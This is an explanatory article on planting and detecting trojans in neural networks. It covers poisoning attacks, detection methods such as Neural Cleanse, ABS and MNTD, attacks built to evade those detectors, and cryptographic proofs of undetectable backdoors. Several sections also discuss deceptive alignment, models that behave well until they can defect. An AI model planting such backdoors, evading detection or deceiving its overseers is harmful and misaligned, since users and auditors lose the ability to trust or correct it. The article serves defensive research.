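# Trojan and backdoor detection competitions and what they revealed

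## Hidden triggers in neural networks and the problem set in 2021

A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that stays dormant until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a prompt or a date. The resulting output is called the payload. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into fixed classes, the payload is usually one particular wrong class, known as the target label. For a language model, it might be insecure code. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as an honestly trained one, so its owner has no ordinary reason to suspect a backdoor.

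Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, credit the first demonstrations of hidden triggers to Arturo Geigel in 2013 and to two papers from 2017. One of these, *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), became a template for much later work. Training a large network could then take weeks on many processors, so many people paid a cloud provider to do it or downloaded a trained model and adapted it. The three researchers, at New York University, wanted to know what a dishonest supplier could do without being caught.

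### A digit classifier with one white pixel

The standard toy problem is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. Linux Magazine's *Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes an attack on it that anyone with a laptop can reproduce. The attacker takes 600 of the training images, or one percent, turns a single pixel white in each at a spot near the corner where the background is usually black, and changes every label to 8, regardless of the actual digit. The network is then trained as usual. Training adjusts its weights to reduce errors on all 60,000 images at once, and the easiest way to get the 600 altered ones "right" is to treat the white pixel as overwhelming evidence for an 8. The network still learns to classify ordinary digits from the other 59,400 images.

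Gu and colleagues tested this with a bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. Their clean network was 99.5% accurate. The trojaned networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the clean network's, and sometimes slightly lower. When the pixel was present, they gave the attacker's label at least 99.9% of the time. A harder variant, in which the pixel made the network label every digit as the next one up, worked almost as well. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the clean network, and the attack failed on 0.56% of triggered images.

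A clean test set of any size cannot expose a backdoor, because none of its images contains the trigger. The score measures only the behaviour that the attacker deliberately left unchanged. Gu and colleagues formalise this. The user accepts weights Θ if accuracy on held-out data reaches a target a\*, so that A(F_Θ, D_valid) ≥ a\*. This rule does not involve the attacker's secret test P, where P(x) = 1 when input x contains the trigger. The attacker picks weights that meet the user's target and also produce the attacker's label l(x) whenever P(x) = 1.

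The user also cannot simply try every possible trigger. Even in a toy example with 28-by-28-pixel images, a black-and-white patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 512 possible patterns and 676 possible positions, which makes about 346,000 candidates. A 5-by-5 patch raises the number to about 19 billion.

The attack also works beyond the toy example. Gu and colleagues trained a US traffic sign detector to classify stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs, and it did so on more than 90% of the doctored images. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

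### Ways in, and what the defender has to work with

A trojan can enter through the data, the training process or the weights. Data poisoning needs the least access, because the attacker only alters or adds training examples and the victim trains the network. An attacker who runs the training can also adjust settings such as the learning rate until the network learns the trojan, as Gu and colleagues had to do in some of their runs. An attacker who supplies the finished model can set its weights directly. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, modelled an attacker who uploads a finished network to a public model library, since that attacker has the most freedom to make the trojan hard to find.

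Retraining a trojaned model for a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor. *BadNets* tested this by retraining the last layers of a trojaned US sign detector on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained model was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate when the old trigger was present. When the attacker first amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger by a factor of 20, accuracy was 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% with the trigger.

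A defender's options depend on their access to the model and to data. With white-box access, a defender can read the weights and internal activations, while black-box access only allows them to send inputs and look at outputs. Most defenders have some clean data. In the usual form of the problem, as Mazeika and colleagues describe it, the detector gets the network and perhaps clean examples, but never an input with the trigger in it. Contest organisers often add example models labelled "trojaned" or "clean", which entrants can use to train a detector. A company that downloads one model from a stranger has no such examples unless it builds its own and guesses correctly how the attacker works.

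A copy of the model from before the tampering can make it much easier to find out what was changed. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared language models before and after extra training on a narrow subject. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, took the average difference between the internal activations on the first five tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and translated that difference into words. The words often revealed the subject of the training. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at naming the broad purpose of the training as investigators who could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better on the details. The models carried false facts, bad advice or secret words rather than triggers, so the experiment leaves open how well the comparison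 would work against a trojan built to evade it. The method also requires the original model, which is available to someone who sends a public model to a contractor for fine-tuning but usually not to someone who buys a finished product.

### Five tasks and two measures

"Finding a trojan" can mean several different things, and a method may manage one of them and fail at the next.

| Task | Question | Answer for the digit classifier |
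|---|---|---|
| Detection | Does this model contain a trojan at all? | Yes |
| Naming the payload | What does the trojan make the model do? | Answer "8" |
| Elicitation | Which input, planted or not, produces the payload? | Any mark that turns other digits into an 8 |
| Trigger recovery | Which trigger did the attacker plant? | One white pixel at a given position |
| Removal | Can we change the model so that the trojan stops working? | The pixel no longer affects the answer, and accuracy on clean digits holds up |

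Detection can work even when the trigger is unknown, for example by finding statistical anomalies in the weights. Elicitation can succeed without recovery, because a model may respond to patterns that nobody planted. Mazeika and colleagues note that an attacker can accidentally insert several working triggers, so it is unreasonable to expect every search to find the intended one. Removal does not require finding anything first, but it is hard to verify because a similar trigger may still work after the known one stops working.

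The usual metric for detection is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector gives each model a suspicion score, and AUROC is the chance that a random trojaned model scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. For example, if three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the trojaned model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 89%.

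AUROC measures how well a detector ranks models, but it doesn't determine the threshold for calling a model suspicious. It also doesn't reflect how rare trojans are. Half the models in a contest may be trojaned, but if only 10 in a library of 10,000 are, a detector that catches 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean models will raise about 500 false alarms while catching nine trojans.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan's payload appears. If 200 test digits carry the white pixel and the network classifies 190 of them as 8, the rate is 95%. Researchers should check the sample for genuine eights, because if 20 of the 200 are eights, a network with no trojan that classifies them correctly will still score 10%. Researchers also use this measure for elicitation, to test how often a pattern found by the defender sets off the payload.

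### What the 2021 paper asked for

Trojan research developed within computer security, and few people connected it with the safety of advanced AI. Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt (2021) made the connection in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, an agenda for machine-learning researchers in general. They divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Monitoring included a problem they called hidden model functionality, which they divided into backdoors and "emergent hazardous capabilities", meaning abilities that a model acquires without its developers intending or noticing it.

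Their example of a backdoor was a face-recognition system that guards a building and lets in anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. They worried more about models that act over many steps, where a trigger could set off a coherent and destructive series of actions. They also thought backdoor attacks were getting easier. Developers were training on uncurated text and images from the internet, where anyone can post a few poisoned examples, and were building many products on one upstream model, so a single compromise could spread.

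The authors asked for better detectors, and to test them they wanted researchers to "simulate an adaptive competition where researchers take the role of both attackers and auditors". Good results against last year's attacks are weak evidence that a detector works if nobody has tried to evade it. The US government's TrojAI programme had been running detection contests since 2019. The authors also asked for ways to cleanse a model, reconstruct a clean dataset from it, spot poisoned training data, and deal with trojans that an attacker inserts by hand, without poisoning any data.

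Hendrycks and colleagues also discussed emergent capabilities, which arise without an attacker. To test whether a tool for finding unknown capabilities is sensitive enough, they suggested deliberately implanting hidden functionality, as in a trojan, and checking that the tool finds it. They warned that it may be hard to tell whether a capability has been removed or merely obscured.

### Planted trojans as a stand-in for unplanned behaviour

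Existential risk is only implicit in the 2021 paper. Hendrycks explained in a comment for the *Alignment Newsletter* that he and his coauthors had kept it that way so as not to alienate academic readers. He wrote that work on hidden functionality helps avoid "treacherous turns", in which an AI system behaves well until it is in a position to stop. He called backdoors a "potentially useful related problem" because they also require detecting a latent change in behaviour that may be sharp. A year later, the organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge went further and called trojans the closest modern analogue to a treacherous turn.

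*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, compares backdoors to deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model works out what its training rewards and performs accordingly until it finds clues that training is over. The deceptive model is like a trojaned network, the clues are like the trigger, and a truly well-behaved model is like a clean network. In both cases, the two models behave alike on ordinary inputs.

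An obvious weakness of the analogy is that a trigger planted by a person may be nothing like behaviour that arises by itself. A forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote lists this among the criticisms of the field. Most trojans at the time changed a predicted class, while a real hidden plan could be far more complicated, and training might conceal it in a way that no human attacker would choose. ARC adds that deceptive alignment would arise from ordinary training, without an attacker, and that its trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation. That difference can determine whether a defence works. One of ARC's methods provably catches triggers chosen at random, but ARC doubts that it would work against deceptive alignment, because it exploits the randomness.

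Later experiments give the objection some support, but they differ on whether planting makes behaviour easier or harder to find. The traces that Minder and colleagues found suggest that narrowly planted behaviour is too easy to find. They suspect a form of overfitting, and the traces mostly disappeared when unrelated text was mixed into the training data. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. They examined 19 small language models with harmless quirks that researchers had installed by different methods. A simple tool that translates internal activations into words recovered the quirk better in models that had kept more of their original abilities; the correlation with scores on a general-knowledge test was 0.76. Two of the models showed their quirk equally often, about 71% of the time, but one had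 started to repeat itself in ordinary conversation, and the tool found fewer relevant words in that model. The success rate for detecting planted behaviour therefore depends partly on how the behaviour was planted. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a test model still has its general abilities and natural outputs, and averaging its weights partway back towards the original if it does not.

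Despite this objection, planted trojans are useful for testing detection methods because somebody knows the right answer. If an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary model, no one can tell whether there was nothing to find or the method doesn't work. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2024), *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic compared models with planted flaws to laboratory mice that researchers deliberately infect. He conceded that results in mice often fail to carry over to people, and that the same is true of these models, but said they give researchers something concrete to study. He also distinguished deceptive alignment, for which a planted trojan is at best a stand-in, from the threat of a malicious person who tampers with the training data or fine-tunes the system in secret, of which a planted trojan is an actual example.

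When judging whether a method can detect unplanned behaviour, failure on trojans is more informative than success. If a method misses a crude trojan in an otherwise normal model, there is little reason to trust it with anything subtler. Finding the trojan is only a first test, because unplanned behaviour may be harder to detect.

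## The first detection methods, 2018 to 2022

The earliest defences against trojans did not try to detect them. Fine-pruning, for example, removes neurons that contribute little to ordinary classification, and it assumes that the owner already knows the model is trojaned. From 2019 onwards, researchers published methods for testing whether a model is trojaned. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would work as a trigger. Meta-networks are classifiers trained on many example models to recognise trojaned ones. Weight analysis checks the parameters for statistical anomalies without running the model. Most of this work dealt with image classifiers with a short, fixed list of labels, so a defender could examine each label in turn.

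### Neural Cleanse: searching for a trigger, label by label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) detects a trojaned classifier by the size of the smallest overlay that makes it assign the same label to every image. Making a clean digit classifier read every image as an 8 takes a large overlay, because the overlay must overpower the features of the nine other digits. If an attacker has trojaned the classifier to output 8, a few pixels in a corner are enough. The smallest overlay for the attacker's target label can be no larger than the trigger, and attackers usually keep triggers small.

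The method describes an overlay by a pattern Δ, which gives the colour of each pixel, and a mask m, which gives its opacity from 0 to 1. Applied to an image x, the overlay produces

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each label y_t, the defender then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. Here f is the network, and ℓ is the usual classification loss, which is small when the network gives label y_t. The second term is the sum of all the mask values, so a solid 4-by-4 square has a size of 16. The weight λ sets how heavily the search penalises size. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the overlay still redirected more than 99% of the images. Because the mask can take fractional values, the defender can use gradient descent, the same step-by-step procedure that trains networks, but here it changes the overlay and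 leaves the weights alone.

A network with ten labels yields ten masks. To decide whether one is abnormally small, the defender finds the median size and each mask's distance from it. The median of those distances, multiplied by 1.4826, serves as a robust substitute for the standard deviation. Each mask's distance divided by this number is its anomaly index, and a mask on the small side with an index above 2 marks its label as suspicious. Here is an example with invented sizes:

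| Label | Mask size | Distance from the median (64) | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 81 | 17 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 49 | 15 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 70 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 55 | 9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 88 | 24 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 58 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 74 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 12 | 52 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 66 | 2 | 0.1 |

The median distance is 9.5, and 9.5 × 1.4826 is about 14.1. Label 8 scores 52 / 14.1, or 3.7, so the defender concludes that the network has a trojan with target label 8.

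Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this method on six trojaned networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts had an index below 2. The method flagged the correct target label each time, but in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels it also flagged 23 that were not targets.

Recovering the trigger was harder. In the four networks trojaned by the *BadNets* method, the reconstructed overlay was in the right place but smaller than the planted one (12 against 16 for digits, and 171 against 576 for one of the face recognisers). The other two networks were trojaned by an attack whose trigger is designed to excite particular neurons. Their reconstructed overlays looked different from the planted ones, appeared in a different part of the image and were between a sixth and an eleventh of the size. They still worked on more than 97.5%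 of images, so the search had produced unintended triggers that led to the same payload.

To remove the backdoor from one of those two networks, the researchers pruned the 30% of neurons that responded most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. The reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who knew only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the network nearly safe. Retraining worked better than pruning. The researchers stamped the reconstructed trigger on correctly labelled images and trained for one pass over a small dataset, after which the attacker's trigger succeeded at most 6.7% of the time in any of the six networks.

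### When the smallest mask gives nothing away

Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being much smaller than the natural differences between classes. If label 8 in the example had needed a mask of 40, its index would have been 1.7 and the network would have been judged clean. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that, on traffic sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, detection failed once the planted square was larger than 14 by 14. The limit varies with the task. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested the method on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It detected every trojan whose trigger covered 4% of the image or less, 40% of those at 6%, and none of those above 6%.

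The outlier test also needs most labels to be clean. With separate trojans for more than eight of the 43 traffic signs, small masks were no longer unusual enough for the test to flag, even though the search still reconstructed each trigger correctly. A person looking at the masks could have spotted the problem.

Another assumption is that the trigger works on images of every class. If the trigger only makes the model label stop signs as speed-limit signs, the defender has to search each pair of source and target labels, which in the simplest version multiplies the work by the number of labels. An "all-to-all" trojan, like the *BadNets* variant that changed each digit's label to the next digit, has no single target label. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reported an AUROC of 51 to 52% for Neural Cleanse on such trojans, which is close to guessing.

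An attacker can use a photo filter as a trigger instead of a patch. The filter shifts the colours of the whole image, and the change to each pixel depends on its original colour. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues pointed out that existing inversion methods missed such style changes because they assumed a fixed pattern in the input.

Even with a small patch, the search can find the wrong pattern. Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle that made a network classify images as airplanes. Neural Cleanse produced something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and something like an airplane wing the other 40%, depending on the random starting point. A wing is a real feature of airplanes, and pasting it on other images can also change their label. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes the same problem, with a reconstructed CIFAR-10 trigger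 that resembled an airplane.

### ABS: stimulating one neuron at a time

Liu and colleagues looked inside the network for a better starting point for the search. Their method, ABS (artificial brain stimulation), is named after experiments in which researchers apply a current to part of a brain and observe the effect. The defender runs a clean image through the network, then varies the activation of one neuron while holding the others in its layer fixed. In their example, a neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary image of an airplane. Raising it to 70 increases the output for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2 and changes the network's answer.

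A neuron is suspicious if it raises the model's output for the same label on every available image. Liu and colleagues scored each neuron by its weakest effect on any image and by how much more it raised one label than any other. This filters out many ordinary neurons, such as one that detects a feature shared by two classes and so raises both labels.

ABS then applies inversion to each of the ten most suspicious neurons, searching for a small overlay that pushes the neuron to the dangerous value while changing its neighbours as little as possible. This is usually impossible for an ordinary neuron, since the same pixels drive many neurons at once, but a neuron that responds to a planted trigger is easier to move independently. Finally, the defender stamps the overlay on images that the search did not use and counts how many the model reclassifies as the target label.

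One clean image per label is enough for this, because the trojan should respond whichever image the search starts from. Liu and colleagues tested 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks. The reconstructed triggers worked on at least 90% of images in nearly all the trojaned networks, and on 77% in the worst case. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse identified the right target label in 60 to 73% of networks with patch or similar pixel-based triggers when it had all 50,000 training images, and in 7 to 27% with one image per label. The corresponding figures for ABS are 98 to 100%, but these are average success rates of the reconstructed triggers, not shares of networks correctly flagged. Most of the triggers also covered about 6% of the image, a size at which Neural Cleanse already performed poorly. The comparison supports the claim that ABS needs less data, but gives little indication of how much less.

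ABS looks for trojans by stimulating one neuron at a time, so it may miss a trojan that needs several neurons to act together. Testing every combination would take far too long. Liu and colleagues trained networks with three different penalties meant to spread the trojan across more neurons. ABS still detected these trojans once they widened the search from 10 candidate neurons to 40, but they accepted that a more sophisticated attack might evade it. They also assumed that each target label had only one trigger, which worked on nearly any image. ABS could detect trojans triggered by simple photo filters, because it can search for a basic image transformation instead of a patch.

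Clean networks also complicated detection because they can contain natural trojans, which are learned shortcuts that work much like triggers. In some CIFAR-10 networks that nobody had trojaned, ABS found a pattern resembling antlers that made the network classify up to 80% of images as "deer". The network had learned this shortcut because most deer in the training photographs have antlers.

The same ambiguity arose when the researchers scanned 30 networks from a public library. ABS produced a pattern that made one age classifier assign 88.1% of 1,000 test images to the 25-to-32 age group, while the highest figure among the 14 other age classifiers was 57%. Liu and colleagues called the network suspicious, "or at least faulty", but had no way to tell whether someone had tampered with it.

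### MNTD: learning from thousands of example models

Xu and colleagues' MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) treats detection as a classification problem in which each example is a whole network, and it does not reconstruct the trigger. The defender first trains many "shadow models" for the same task as the suspect network, half of them clean and half trojaned.

Since the defender does not know which attack was used, the trojaned half of the shadow models should cover many kinds of attack. In a method they call jumbo learning, Xu and colleagues randomly choose the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency, the target label, and the share of training data to poison for each trojaned shadow model. In the main experiments, they trained 2,048 trojaned and 2,048 clean shadow models per task.

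MNTD then turns the network into numbers by sending it ten inputs, called queries, and recording its outputs. With ten classes, each output is a list of ten scores, so the ten queries give 100 numbers. A small neural network, the meta-classifier, takes these numbers as input and produces a suspicion score.

Ordinary images would make poor queries because trojaned and clean networks produce similar outputs on them. MNTD therefore starts with random noise and uses gradient descent to adjust the queries and the meta-classifier together, until the outputs separate trojaned from clean shadow models as well as possible. The finished queries need not look like a digit or a trigger. Adjusting them requires full access to the shadow models, which the defender has from training them. The defender needs only the suspect network's outputs on ten queries, so black-box access is enough if the network returns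 a score for every class.

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on images, speech commands, electricity records and film reviews. Its AUROC averaged 97%, with a low of 89% on the reviews. For patch triggers on CIFAR-10 it scored 92%, compared with 54% for Neural Cleanse. MNTD worked even with inaccurate shadow models. The defender had only 2% of the original training data, and the CIFAR-10 shadow models were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the networks under inspection. Preparation took about 14 hours for the digit task, but MNTD could then check a network in under three milliseconds, while Neural Cleanse took 57 seconds.

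How well MNTD works depends on how closely its shadow models resemble the suspect model, but it still performed well despite some differences. Its shadow models each had a single target label, yet it scored above 98% on all-to-all trojans. It also detected trojans that attackers had inserted without poisoning the original data. It did less well on unfamiliar architectures. In a task of telling dogs from cats, AUROC fell to between 81 and 90% when the suspect's architecture was left out of training, although that test also used far fewer shadow models.

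The detector needed trojaned examples to work reliably. A version trained only on clean shadow models to flag anything unusual scored almost 100% on one task but no better than guessing on others. A network can be unusual for many harmless reasons, and clean examples alone do not show which differences indicate a trojan.

MNTD is also vulnerable to an attacker who knows its queries and meta-classifier, and who can therefore train a trojaned network to score as clean. Any fixed, published detector may share this weakness. Xu and colleagues found that this attack always defeated the plain version of MNTD, with a negligible loss of accuracy. They responded by giving the meta-classifier secret random weights, training only the queries, and drawing new weights for later checks. Against an attacker who knew the procedure but not the weights, this version scored between 76 and 97%.

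### Weight analysis: traces in the parameters

All three methods have to run the suspect network, but *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) showed that a defender can sometimes detect a trojan from the last layer's weights alone.

In a typical classifier, the earlier layers turn an image into a list of features z, none of them negative. The last layer has a row of weights W_i for each class and multiplies it by the features to get that class's score. During training, each example changes every row by

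W_i ← W_i + η · (y_i − ŷ_i) · z

where η is the learning rate, y_i is 1 if the example has label i and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_i is the probability the network currently gives that label. The bracket is positive only for examples labelled i. In a clean digit classifier, then, only images of eights push the weights for 8 upwards, and all other images push them down.

Poisoning changes this balance because the attacker has labelled images of every digit as 8, and a small trigger leaves most of each original digit visible. Training therefore pushes up the weights in the row for 8 on features of all ten digits, and the row's average weight tends to end up higher than that of the other rows. This argument hardly depends on the trigger's shape.

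To measure the effect, Fields and colleagues averaged each row and computed

Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

In an invented example with eight classes, seven have row averages running from −0.020 to −0.012, and the eighth has an average of 0.004. Q is 0.016 / 0.024, or 0.67. A standard statistical table gives 0.468 as the cutoff for an outlier among eight values at 90% confidence, so this network looks trojaned, and the row with the highest average indicates the payload. If the top row had averaged −0.010 instead, Q would have been 0.2, below the cutoff.

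The researchers tested this on 174 trojaned and 502 clean networks from the TrojAI programme. With a threshold of 0.38, they missed 2% of the networks with patch triggers and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Trojans triggered by photo filters were harder to detect. The paper's list of thresholds shows 16% of them missed at a false-alarm rate of 9%, although its text gives the miss rate as 2%. Since the researchers chose these thresholds using the same networks, results on new networks would probably be somewhat worse.

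By the same explanation, the test should fail when a trigger works on only one class, because the other classes give the target row no extra pushes. It can also fail when the target row starts unusually low, because the row can rise and still not stand out, as happened with an age classifier. An attacker can also train a model to evade the test. When Fields and colleagues penalized the gap between the target row and the others during training, the signature disappeared. Accuracy on clean images dropped from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the trigger's success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. The penalty left an unusual cluster of slightly negative weights, but a defender would have to know to look for it.

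Other weight-analysis methods replace this hand-made statistic with a classifier trained on the parameters of networks labelled as clean or trojaned. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the TrojAI programme's final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) say that weight analysis in general is fast and performs best on smaller models when such labelled networks are available.

### Requirements, and expectations in early 2022

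The methods suit different defenders, depending on their access to the model and on the data and example models they have.

| Method | Access to the model | Clean data | Example models | Kind of trojan it expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | White-box | A set of labelled images | None | A small, fixed patch that works on every class |
| ABS | White-box | One image per label | None | A patch or simple filter that acts through one neuron |
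| MNTD | Black-box, with a score for each class | A small set for training the shadow models | Many, half of them trojaned | One similar enough to those in the shadow models |
| Last-layer weight test | White-box, weights only | None | None, though they help to set the threshold | Any trigger that sends all classes to one label |

By early 2022, detection looked fairly successful on the benchmarks researchers used. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that recent detectors performed well on existing attacks, in many cases with an AUROC above 90%, but they did not think this settled whether trojans are easy or hard to find. Most of those scores came from standard attacks that were not designed to evade detection. When researchers tested a detector against an attacker who knew how it worked, they had usually designed the attack themselves, as with ABS, MNTD and the last-layer test. Neural Cleanse,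 ABS and MNTD were later baselines in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, whose organisers modified the trojans to make them harder to detect.

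## The 2022 proof that some backdoors cannot be detected

Attackers can design trojans to evade each new detector, and defenders can respond with a better one. In April 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir published *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, which examined whether backdoors could also evade detectors nobody has invented yet. They applied the standards of cryptography, where researchers prove that breaking a system would mean solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Their first main result is that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect by querying it. Their second is that, in certain simple networks, an attacker can also hide a backdoor from a tester who reads every weight.

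"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications it held back. But the company may have kept a secret way to alter any application slightly, for example by changing the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants. The paper examines whether the bank could ever find out.

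### What "undetectable" means

In the paper, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains a classifier h̃ and also produces a secret key. The second uses the key to turn an input x into a triggered input x′, which differs from x by no more than a set distance. With two classes, labelled −1 and 1, the classifier's answer flips:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

This is more general than a sticker or a white pixel, because the key may produce a different trigger for each input.

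Whether a backdoor is undetectable depends on what it is compared with, so the definition includes an honest training method. A tester A receives either an honestly trained classifier h or a backdoored one h̃, and outputs 1 to mean "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester satisfies

| Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] | ≤ a negligible amount

Cryptographers call this computational indistinguishability. A tester is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, the security parameter. The attacker can raise n to make the backdoor harder to find. The difference is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse polynomial as n grows. An efficient tester that flags 5% of clean models will therefore flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, and its AUROC will be practically 50%.

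The proof holds even if the tester knows exactly how the attack works, because only the key is secret. The tester can train thousands of clean and backdoored models, as the MNTD detector does, and still learn nothing that helps it decide whether the model being tested has a backdoor. The proof does require a limit on the tester's running time, because a tester with unlimited time could search for the key.

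Goldwasser and colleagues define two main versions, which differ in what the tester can see:

- A backdoor is **black-box undetectable** if no efficient tester can detect it by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs.
- A backdoor is **white-box undetectable** if no efficient tester can detect it even with a complete description of the model, including every weight.

White-box undetectability is the stronger property, because anyone who has the weights can also run the model on any input they like.

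### A backdoor keyed to a digital signature

A digital signature scheme uses a secret signing key and a public verification key. The owner of the signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures for many others.

In the signature backdoor, the classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier outputs whichever class the attacker chose. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the clean classifier. The attacker keeps the signing key, and the model contains only the verification key.

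The proof is a reduction showing that a successful tester could be used to forge signatures. Suppose a tester finds an input on which the clean and backdoored classifiers disagree. They disagree only when the input contains a valid signature, so the tester has produced one without the signing key, which is a forgery. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm can forge a signature with more than negligible probability, so no efficient tester can find such an input with more than negligible probability.

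The backdoor is black-box undetectable because both classifiers give identical answers unless a query contains a valid signature. A tester who can only send queries therefore has no greater chance of telling the classifiers apart than of forging a signature.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and cryptographers can build secure signatures from any of them. Put more simply, the result holds as long as any kind of cryptography is possible, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*.

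The theorem covers every training method, and the attacker can add the backdoor to a finished classifier without the training data. For a signature of n bits, the attacker has to change at most n + 1 of the numbers in an input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so with a 512-bit signature the attacker would have to change at most 513 of them, or about a third of one percent.

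A simple secret password would also be almost impossible to find by random testing. An input that must meet 100 independent yes-or-no conditions does so by chance about once in 10³⁰ tries. But anyone who reads the network could work out the password, and anyone who sees enough triggered inputs could learn to copy it, while the signature backdoor has neither weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues use the term non-replicability to mean that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help an observer make new ones. They argue that an observer could create a new pair of keys, put the new verification key into a copy of the model, and produce any number of triggered inputs for that copy. Unless the observer can forge signatures, seeing real triggered inputs helps no more than making these.

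The signature backdoor reverses the usual relationship between detection and elicitation. Someone who reads the network may well notice a signature check, which a loan classifier does not need, and conclude that the model has a backdoor. But they still cannot find an input that activates it, because the reduction holds even when the tester can see the weights. Trigger inversion also fails, because no single pattern works on every input. The network may still have ordinary weaknesses that produce the same wrong answer, but the clean version would have them too.

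### A backdoor in the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a simpler kind of model, the random Fourier feature network, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It has one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and then leaves alone. Each hidden unit computes a "feature" of the input x:

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

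Here gᵢ is a list of random weights drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the inputs after each is multiplied by its weight, and bᵢ is a random shift. Training adjusts only the final weights wᵢ, and the network's answer is the sign of w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … .

The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data but draws the hidden weights from a slightly different distribution, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". It looks like an ordinary Gaussian cloud from almost any direction, but along one secret direction the points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. The secret direction and the spacing make up the key k. For every hidden unit with weight vector gᵢ, the inner product ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5 or −1.5.

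Adding k to any input therefore shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd multiple of π, which reverses the cosine's sign. Suppose three features have the values 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, and their final weights are 1, 2 and 1. The sum is 0.7, so the network outputs 1. With the key added, the features become −0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, the sum is −0.7, and the output is −1. The key flips the output whatever the final weights are, provided the original sum was not too close to zero.

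The proof that nobody can detect this is again a reduction. If an efficient tester could distinguish the backdoored networks from clean ones, someone with a batch of weights of unknown origin could use them as a hidden layer, train the final weights normally and run the tester on the network. The result would show whether the batch came from the Gaussian or the pancake distribution. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang had shown in 2021 that telling such distributions apart is at least as hard as certain lattice problems.

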